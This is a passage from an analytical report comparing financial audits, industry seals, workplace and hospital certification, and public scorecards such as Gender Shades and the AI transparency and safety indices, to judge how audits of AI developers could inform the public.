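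Detailed reports on AI developers might have more influence than these opinions did. Listed companies already have to disclose their main risks, and analysts are paid to study them. Outsiders know much less about a frontier developer's internal models or the tests it has skipped, so an auditor has a better chance of telling them something new. But the auditor would have to name specific faults. British auditors mostly described where errors might occur, and a report that only listed the kinds of risk a developer's models pose would probably get the same response.

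### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB has come under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one member of the board, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 completed enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before.

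The board keeps its legal powers to inspect and punish audit firms, but it has begun to loosen its rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted to ease the quality-control standard (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

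Published inspection results improved sharply. The PCAOB found serious failings in 26% of the audits it inspected at the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article expresses doubt that the firms could have improved so much so quickly. It notes that the board dated the four reports between May and July 2026, whereas a year earlier it had dated all four on the same day in February. One possible explanation, which the article describes as speculation, is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. In October, PCAOB staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

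Chance alone would produce a fall as large as the one from 2024 to 2025 only once in 14,000 times, according to the article. That calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, but inspectors choose many of them because they look risky. A change in how inspectors choose audits could lower the rate even if the audits and the inspectors' standards stayed the same. The published figures therefore can't show whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient.

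The PCAOB may also change what it publishes. In a June speech (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*), the chairman said that inspectors should concentrate on firms' quality controls and use individual audits to check how those controls work in practice. The law seals criticisms of quality controls, so this could move the most important findings out of public view. Logothetis said he did not intend to make the reports less transparent. In slides that the board has not approved, PCAOB staff propose labelling each public finding by severity, with "audit failure" as the worst label for a faulty audit. The change would make the reports easier to interpret but remove minor findings that are now public.

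### Publication compared with inspection and law

Researchers cannot completely separate the effects of inspection from those of publication, because every PCAOB inspection leads to a public report. The best evidence that audits improved comes from studies of which firms could be inspected and what inspectors criticised. Publication more clearly affects audit firms' business, mainly through lawsuits and the loss of clients after the board unseals findings. Evidence that investors learn much from audit opinions, even long ones, is weak.

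Publication also lets outsiders check the regulator. If the PCAOB had kept its inspection results secret, nobody outside it could have questioned the sudden fall in failings. This is a reason to publish results even when customers ignore them, especially if the inspector depends on politicians or the industry for its budget.

Frontier AI auditors would have to rely on publication much more than financial auditors do. A financial auditor can get an error corrected in private because the company needs its signature. AI developers generally do not need an auditor's approval to release a model, so an auditor that finds a fault can only try to persuade the developer, or publish the finding if its contract allows. No body like the PCAOB inspects the AI auditors, either. It would be fairly easy to write the sealed-criticism model into a contract that sets a fixed deadline for repairs and requires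 automatic publication if the developer misses it. But someone other than the developer would have to decide whether the repair was good enough, and do so within months, before the developer had replaced the model.

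## What seals and certificates have been worth

Investors who lose money because an auditor approved false accounts can sometimes sue the auditor. Most organisations that sell seals and certificates face much less risk when they are wrong, and the companies they certify usually pay them. Critics therefore object that certificates are mainly marketing, since companies buy them to attract customers and certifiers want to sell as many as they can. Lizzeri's model, in which a certifier earns most by revealing only that a company passed, supports this objection.

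Researchers can test this objection by comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones. If the certified companies behave better, the certificate gives customers useful information, even if it only attracted companies that were already good. Showing that certification itself improves companies is harder, because researchers have to follow them from well before they apply.

### Privacy seals on websites

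From the late 1990s, TRUSTe sold privacy seals, which websites displayed where customers registered or paid. Microsoft and eBay had them. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on sites' own descriptions of their privacy practices.

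In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Edelman checked certified sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman used these ratings for about half a million popular sites and compared TRUSTe with BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

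| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among sites without that seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In this sample, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had a TRUSTe seal, so seeing the seal should have made a well-informed visitor slightly more suspicious. The difference remained significant when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. A later journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same pattern.

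Direct Revenue, one of the companies TRUSTe certified, made advertising software that was known to install itself without permission and to pose as a printer driver when users tried to remove it. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict what a site's downloads contained or how much email it sent, so a site could meet the standard and still do things most visitors would have expected the seal to rule out.

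TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. If so, certification led to some unpublicized changes, though TRUSTe's figures do not show whether they were important. TRUSTe's record after certification was worse. Edelman counted 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, none of which had led TRUSTe to require a change, inspect a site or withdraw a seal.

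TRUSTe also seems to have become less selective. None of the 61 sites it had certified by July 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites on its list in January 2006. These figures are rough, because Edelman had to judge the old lists by how the sites behaved years later. But they fit Edelman's explanation that a poor seal can survive because respectable early members give it a good reputation and users are slow to notice when the membership changes. Websites, meanwhile, could show the seal to only some visitors and measure whether it increased registrations.

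BBBOnLine's better result rests on only three bad sites and could be due to chance. But its evaluation was more detailed, and applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which made approval slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

In November 2014 TRUSTe agreed to settle FTC charges that it had deceived consumers. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It had also misrepresented itself as a non-profit after becoming a for-profit company in 2008. The settlement cost TRUSTe $200,000 (The Register, *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges*, 2014). For years, visitors who saw TRUSTe's seal on a website could not tell whether it had done that year's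 check.

### The chemical industry's pledge

Responsible Care began in 1989, when the American chemical industry was trying to recover its reputation after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, where a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

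*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. It weighted each chemical by how dangerous a spill would be, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme started.

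Neither of two statistical models showed any sign that membership made companies improve faster. In the first, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The second allowed for permanent differences between companies, and the gap was no longer significant, so King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. Members might also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported emissions more accurately.

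The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the study period, so members could truthfully have advertised large reductions. Only the comparison with non-members showed that Responsible Care probably did not cause the reductions. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies that did not join.

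The study may have put pressure on the industry. An industry representative responded to it by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in making Responsible Care more effective. The attacks of September 2001 also gave chemical companies an obvious reason to want better security. Still, a public finding about the seal seems to have led to changes in it.

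### Certified workplaces

The evidence is more favourable for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required procedures and did not set a maximum number of accidents. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and certification reduced the number of cases by an estimated 20%.

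A Danish study supports the first result but not the second. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones. The risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the certified workplaces two years before certification, and it had barely changed three years after, at 15% lower. The study also found no fall in reportable accidents overall, so less serious accidents do not explain the disagreement with the American study.

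Timing might explain some of it, because a company preparing for certification may fix its worst hazards long before an auditor arrives. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether certified workplaces improved early in this way or safe workplaces were more likely to apply. The difference hardly matters to a buyer choosing a supplier, since certified workplaces were safer in both countries, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to reduce accidents by encouraging certification.

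A certificate distinguishes good companies from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to earn. Safe workplaces may have been more likely to seek OHSAS 18001 because they had less to change before they could pass, while dangerous ones had to spend money and retrain people. TRUSTe's rules did not cover spyware, so distributing it did not make it harder for a site to pass.

Certifiers supplied the American study's certification data, and at least one has used the result to sell its services. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* presents the findings as applicable to all such systems, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues describe them only as promising evidence for ISO 45001, the standard that replaced OHSAS 18001.

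### Accredited hospitals

American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must pass an inspection by either a state agency or a private accreditor, whichever they choose. Nearly nine in ten use an accreditor, most often the Joint Commission. Researchers compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed, using the records of 4.2 million older patients. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-reviewed hospitals, a difference that was not significant by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Death rates after six types of surgery were the same, at 2.4%. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for the medical conditions, but patients rated their experience there slightly lower.

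The study shows that patients could learn little more from a private accreditor's approval than from a state agency's. It does not show that inspecting hospitals is useless, because both groups of hospitals had been inspected. The Joint Commission's approval was no better a guide than its smaller competitors' approval.

Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon who disputed the study's implications, counted 170 published articles on accreditation or certification that included a statistical analysis, and found 135 favourable and only 4 unfavourable. The count treats weak and strong studies alike, and journals may be more likely to publish favourable results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, also found mostly positive effects on patients, with 15 studies reporting them and 5 reporting none. However, the studies linking accreditation to lower death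 rates came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of them compared hospitals by how many of the accreditor's standards they met, which a plain pass does not show. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant overall improvement there, and a rise in hospital deaths that the researchers could not explain.

Patients cannot usually read what the accreditors found. In April 2017 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed a rule that would have required accreditors to publish each inspection report within 90 days of giving it to the hospital (CMS, *Notice of Proposed Regulation Changes for Accrediting Organizations (AOs) Transparency*, 2017). One reason was that state inspectors who checked accreditors' work often found serious problems the accreditors had recently missed.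 ProPublica reported in *Accreditors Can Keep Their Hospital Inspection Reports Secret, Feds Decide* that over 99% of the 4,010 hospitals on the Joint Commission's website had full accreditation, and only eight were on track to lose it.

Consumer groups, employers and Medicare's advisory commission supported publication, while accreditors and hospitals opposed it. The Joint Commission argued that it would harm patients by damaging cooperation between hospitals and accreditors, and another accreditor warned that hospitals would go back to hiding problems from inspectors. The second argument is plausible, since candour was also part of the case for keeping nuclear plant ratings secret, but it is less convincing from accreditors that were already missing serious problems while their reports were confidential. CMS withdrew the proposal that summer because, as Healthcare Facilities Today's *CMS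 drops proposal to make survey reports public* (2017) explains, a federal statute prohibits it from disclosing the reports or compelling accreditors to disclose them.

CMS has since turned to regulating the accreditors. Its final rule of June 2026 limits the consulting that accreditors sell to the hospitals they inspect, often just before an inspection. According to CMS (2026), an accreditor that performs badly will have to submit a correction plan that the public can see. State officials will judge performance by accompanying accreditors on inspections, which the American Hospital Association reports will replace the practice of reinspecting some hospitals afterwards. The changes take effect in June 2027. The new method may be easier for hospitals, but accreditors will know when someone is watching them, a problem that the unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat avoided.

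### A factory and a dam

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed about 260 people, many of them trapped by locked exits. The Italian certifier RINA had issued the factory a certificate 22 days earlier under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A Karachi court convicted two men of arson in 2020, but the factory needed fire precautions regardless of how a fire might start.

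RINA had subcontracted the audit to a local firm, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a report by ECCHR, a human rights group that works with the victims' families. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that two inspectors visited and that they had to cover child labour, wages and other subjects as well as safety. Factory owners or the brands they supply usually pay for such audits, though ECCHR does not say who paid for this one. Its report says that owners often know the date of a visit in advance and can look for a lenient auditor, and that auditors seldom interview workers outside the factory.

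RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions must have changed. Either RINA is right, and a factory could become deadly within weeks while its certificate remained valid, or the auditors missed the danger. In both cases, a buyer who relied on the certificate would have been misled.

After the fire, neither RINA nor the body that accredited it would share information about the audit with the workers' representatives, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire*. The owner of the standard temporarily suspended new certificates in Pakistan and arranged unannounced fire inspections of factories already certified. RINA later refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits,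 according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam and had hired the German firm TÜV SÜD to audit it. TÜV SÜD's 126-page report of August 2018, which Emerman (2019) summarised after the collapse in *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam*, certified the dam as stable. But the report also showed cracks in the drainage channels and recommended equipment to detect tiny movements in the soil, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported once journalists had seen it. People living below the dam could have learned much more from those details than from the declaration that it was stable.

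TÜV SÜD's staff had greater doubts in private. One wrote in a May 2018 email, quoted by Fox News (2019), "Everything points that it won't pass." Fox also reports that Vale had dismissed two earlier auditors that refused to certify the dam. Prosecutors alleged Vale's executives pressed a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign or risk losing the contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale*. TÜV SÜD says its declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report.

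If Fox's account is right, Vale went to three auditors, two refused to certify the dam, and Vale used the third's favourable opinion. Models of credit ratings predict this kind of shopping, except that here the public did not know about the other opinions. Anyone told of the two refusals in 2018 would have had good reason to worry, even without understanding the engineering.

### AI management certificates

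AI certificates are too new to have a comparable record. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. The standard sets no limit on a model's error rate or on how dangerous its capabilities may be.

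The certifier checks whether staff follow the written procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The company chooses and pays the certifier, and decides which products and departments the certificate covers. A developer with a high tolerance for risk could document that tolerance, follow its procedures and deserve the certificate.

Large developers and cloud companies have advertised these certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one for several AI services in November 2024 and called itself the first major cloud provider to have one. In January 2025 Anthropic presented itself as one of the first certified frontier developers. Google Cloud also has a certificate, as does Microsoft for its 365 Copilot assistant. Customers can learn little about safety from how early a company was certified, but being early helps the company stand out until its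 rivals are certified too.

Anthropic had held its certificate for about a year when METR criticised the evidence in the company's risk report on automated research. The certificate and the criticism are compatible, because a company can have a sound process for assessing risk and still make a weak argument about a particular model.

If the workplace studies are a guide, companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be better organised than those without. A certificate could therefore help a hospital choose among hundreds of small AI suppliers. It would be much less useful for comparing frontier developers, because there are only a few and all can afford to pass. Procedures that reduce everyday injuries at a factory, where managers can learn from each accident, may also do little to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

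AIUC-1, which the AI Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, is closer to a test of the product. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as handling customers' refunds. Its requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Besides reviewing policies, testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take actions it should not. They repeat these tests at least every quarter, which suits software that changes often better than a yearly visit.

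The company behind AIUC-1 also has an unusual incentive, because its business is insurance for AI agents. Unlike a certifier that earns only fees, an insurer that has to pay when a certified agent fails loses money if the standard is too easy. But a policy may cover only some losses, up to a limit that a catastrophe could far exceed, so the incentive is strongest for ordinary commercial failures. A business that buys a certified agent also learns little from the certificate about the company that trained the underlying model.

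### How HireVue advertised an audit

A company can also turn a full audit into something like a certificate by quoting only its most flattering sentence. HireVue, whose software assesses job applicants from recorded interviews, did this in January 2021. It announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, a practice critics had attacked for years. It also publicised an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, quoting the finding that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

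ORCAA had examined only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it did not support a general claim that HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit had not covered facial analysis or predictions of employees' performance, the products that had drawn most of the criticism. Few readers of the press release could have discovered this, since they had to accept HireVue's confidentiality terms to see the report.

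This is the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about, and the company benefited from it. ORCAA's work may have been good. A contract that let the auditor correct misleading publicity would have helped more than a stricter audit.

### How people respond to AI labels

Labels appear to make people more willing to use AI, at least in hypothetical cases. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Americans about hypothetical uses of AI. A label raised both trust and stated willingness to use the system, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. Participants felt that a label could ease their worries about privacy and data handling, but was less able to address their doubts about how well the AI would perform.

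*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, although people who trusted the organisation behind the seal did trust the system more. Participants most wanted checks that verified the system, but they had the most trouble understanding seals based on this kind of check.

Both studies measured whether people trusted the system, not whether it deserved their trust. A label that makes people trust good and bad systems equally benefits only sellers. In a better test, researchers would label systems of known quality, tell some participants exactly what the label covered, and see whether those participants chose the better system more often. The explanation matters because visitors in Edelman's website study seem to have read a narrow privacy seal as a general sign of honest business.

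### What certificates are good for

Despite this record, there is a reasonable case for certificates. Few customers will read METR's reviews, and a small company buying an AI product lacks the time and expertise to judge them, but it can check for a certificate in a minute. Large buyers can make a certificate a condition of a contract, so that a supplier needs more than a vague reputation for safety to sell to them. Preparing for certification may then lead the supplier to make repairs it would otherwise have postponed, as TRUSTe said happened with all its members.

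When buyers require a certificate, they create demand for the certificate but not necessarily for a strict auditor. ECCHR describes clothing brands that insisted on certificates while pressing factories to lower their prices, so the factories wanted the cheapest certificate they could get. Buyers can do better by asking for the report behind the certificate. Corporate customers of software companies already do this with SOC 2 reports on data security, which list the controls that failed. Suppliers usually share these reports under a confidentiality agreement, so the findings reach customers who can refuse to buy, but not the public.

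The cases suggest several features that a reader could look for in an informative seal:

- The standard covers the harm that readers care about, and a badly run company would find it expensive to meet.
- Someone independent of the certifier checks a sample of certified companies without warning, and publishes how often the certifier was wrong.
- A public register lists refusals, withdrawals and changes of auditor as well as passes.
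- The certificate states which products and versions it covers, what it leaves out, and when the last check took place.
- The certifier loses money or its licence if it passes a company carelessly.

A low failure rate is not on this list because it can mean either that the certifier is lax or that weak applicants fix their faults before applying. Independent checks can distinguish the two. Checks of American hospitals found serious problems that accreditors had missed, while workplace injury records showed that certified employers were safer than others.

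Certifiers' liability may be the most neglected feature. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed responsibility for its listings. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they have not taken reasonable care, and requiring them to publish complaints about the companies they certify. Some proposals for AI would reduce a certified developer's legal liability. This makes the certificate more valuable to the developer, so it becomes more important that the certifier faces consequences for its mistakes.

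Certifiers are unlikely to adopt these features unless someone makes them, because each one raises costs or drives away applicants. A careful certifier can end up with few members when companies are free to choose an easier one, as BBBOnLine did. An insurer that pays for failures has some reason to be strict, as do buyers who suffer from them, but failures can also harm people who are neither, such as those who died at Brumadinho.

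## Public tests and scorecards of AI companies: measured responses

A certifier needs a company's consent and usually its money. Outsiders can test a product that anyone can buy, or grade a company on what it has published, without the company's consent or money, and the company cannot veto the result. Researchers often call these tests audits, although the testers see little that an ordinary customer could not. In a few cases the testers later repeated the measurement, leaving a record of how the companies responded to a bad result.

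### Error rates in face analysis

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold software that classified faces in photographs as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the three products on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, grouped by sex and skin type. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

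The African portraits tended to have lower resolution, which might have explained the errors, so *Gender Shades* analyzed the South African portraits separately. These were as good as the European ones and had the most varied skin types. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the men or the lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The table gives the error rates.

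| Company | Named in February 2018? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

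Microsoft's software went from misclassifying about 56 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women to about four. IBM improved less than it claimed. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. The researchers counted every answer and got 17%.

Amazon and Kairos are a weaker comparison group than they appear. Nobody tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also chose them for specific reasons rather than at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. At the named companies, error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, but this is weak evidence of the audit's effect because the error rate for lighter-skinned men was already close to zero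 and could hardly fall. Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is stronger evidence.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of private feedback. All three named companies learned of the fault before the public did, and IBM released its update only two weeks after the *New York Times* reported the results, so it must have started work earlier. The company may have feared the coming publicity, or its engineers may have wanted to fix a fault they had not known about. Unlike the Wisconsin hospital study, this one had no group that received its results only in private.

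### What happened when Amazon was named

*Actionable Auditing* named Amazon in early 2019. Amazon disputed the result, arguing that the researchers had used an old version of its software and had not tested face recognition, the feature that police used. In October 2019, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. No earlier public test had covered Clarifai. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups for which each product did best and worst.

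| Company | Earlier public test of gender classification? | Gap on gender | Gap on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Amazon's gap on gender had been 31.4 points in August 2018. The two figures come from different photographs, and celebrities may be easier to classify than politicians. But Clarifai still had a large gap on the same celebrity photographs. Companies named in an earlier test therefore did better than newcomers in 2019, as they had in 2018, which makes coincidence less likely. The same few researchers produced most of this evidence, although anyone with access to the products could have checked it at the time.

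The results for age are less encouraging. The software had to estimate each celebrity's age to within eight years, and it was far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the best-classified group. Clarifai had a smaller gap, but it got only 55% of ages right overall, compared with Microsoft's 74%. No earlier test had measured these gaps in age accuracy, so they may have been larger before. Still, *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders publicly test them, much as carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that they expected testers to crash.

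Errors in face recognition can do more harm than errors in gender classification. Police use face recognition to match a suspect's photograph to a name, and a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, mostly from companies, on whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

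In one attempt at repair, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, which created a new problem of consent. Raji and colleagues point out that although the photographers had allowed public use of their pictures, neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to have them used in a face recognition dataset.

The companies later restricted or withdrew the technology as well as improving its accuracy. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it, and Amazon suspended police use for a year, then indefinitely. The protests were probably the main reason, but shareholders and civil rights groups had already cited *Gender Shades* in letters urging companies to stop selling to the police. In 2022 Microsoft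 announced that it would withdraw gender and age classification, including the gender classifier it had improved four years earlier.

### Stanford's Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that other products build on. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced the scores since 2023, using 100 indicators of what developers disclose, from the sources of training data to policies on whistleblowers. A developer generally earns a point for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. For example, a company that reports high energy use scores as well as one that reports low energy use.

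| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 (10 companies) | 58 (14 companies) | 41 (13 companies) |

The average score rose by 21 points in the roughly six months between the first two editions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but collected evidence differently. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which the researchers then published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, only slightly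 higher than the year before, so companies gained most of the points by answering the Index's questions.

Some of the answers were valuable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. Other answers took little effort, such as several companies' statements that they had used no human labour to create training data. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. This change in how companies report is the clearest change in practice that anyone has traced to the Index.

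Most of the 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 came from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, scored between 14 and 32, and the highest scorer of 2024 was no longer included. The researchers also replaced many indicators and made others stricter, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive.

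Even so, seven of those nine scored lower, some of them much lower. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. Stricter indicators cannot explain every loss. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of them in 2025. The two companies that improved were Writer, which sells AI to businesses, and IBM, whose score of 95 was the highest in any edition.

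The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped preparing their own reports, so the researchers had to gather the evidence themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the Index partly measures willingness to fill it in. Some of the fall in Mistral's score may reflect only its decision not to write a report. If customers had treated a missing report as a bad sign, as the theory of unravelling assumes, fewer companies would have stopped.

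Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. They think large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it. Large developers may also score similarly because they have similar secrets to protect, such as where their training data came from.

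The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Corporate buyers may insist on more information because they could face legal trouble over a supplier's training data. But Amazon, which the researchers also class as business-focused, scored 39, slightly below average.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that surveyed developers about their outside testers, publishes an AI Safety Index in which it tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. A panel of outside experts reads the evidence the institute has collected from public documents and companies' answers, then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. The table gives the overall grades from the first three editions, on the American A-to-F scale.

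| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

Most grades rose, but the institute changed some of the experts and the indicators between editions, using 42 indicators in the first, 33 in the second and 35 in the third. Another panel might also weigh the same evidence differently, whereas another team repeating the face test should get similar error rates.

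Meta's rise from F to D shows how hard it is to credit the Index with an improvement. Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, two months after it received the F, and the framework probably helped its next grade. But Meta had already promised to publish one in May 2024, when it and other developers made commitments to governments at a summit in Seoul. The deadline was a later summit in Paris, which began a week after Meta published. The promise explains the timing better than the grade does.

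Grades for existential safety hardly improved. In both 2025 editions, no company received more than a D in this area, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that could surpass humans. Companies can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy within months, but nobody yet knows how to write a convincing plan for controlling such systems. The overall grades could therefore rise while the problem that most worries the institute remained unsolved.

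### What a low score cost

Nobody seems to have measured whether companies lose customers or investment because of a low score on either index. In December 2025 xAI tied for last place in the Transparency Index and received a D from the Future of Life Institute. The next month it announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than its target. Any penalty for the low scores was too small to prevent this, though investors might have offered better terms to a company with higher scores.

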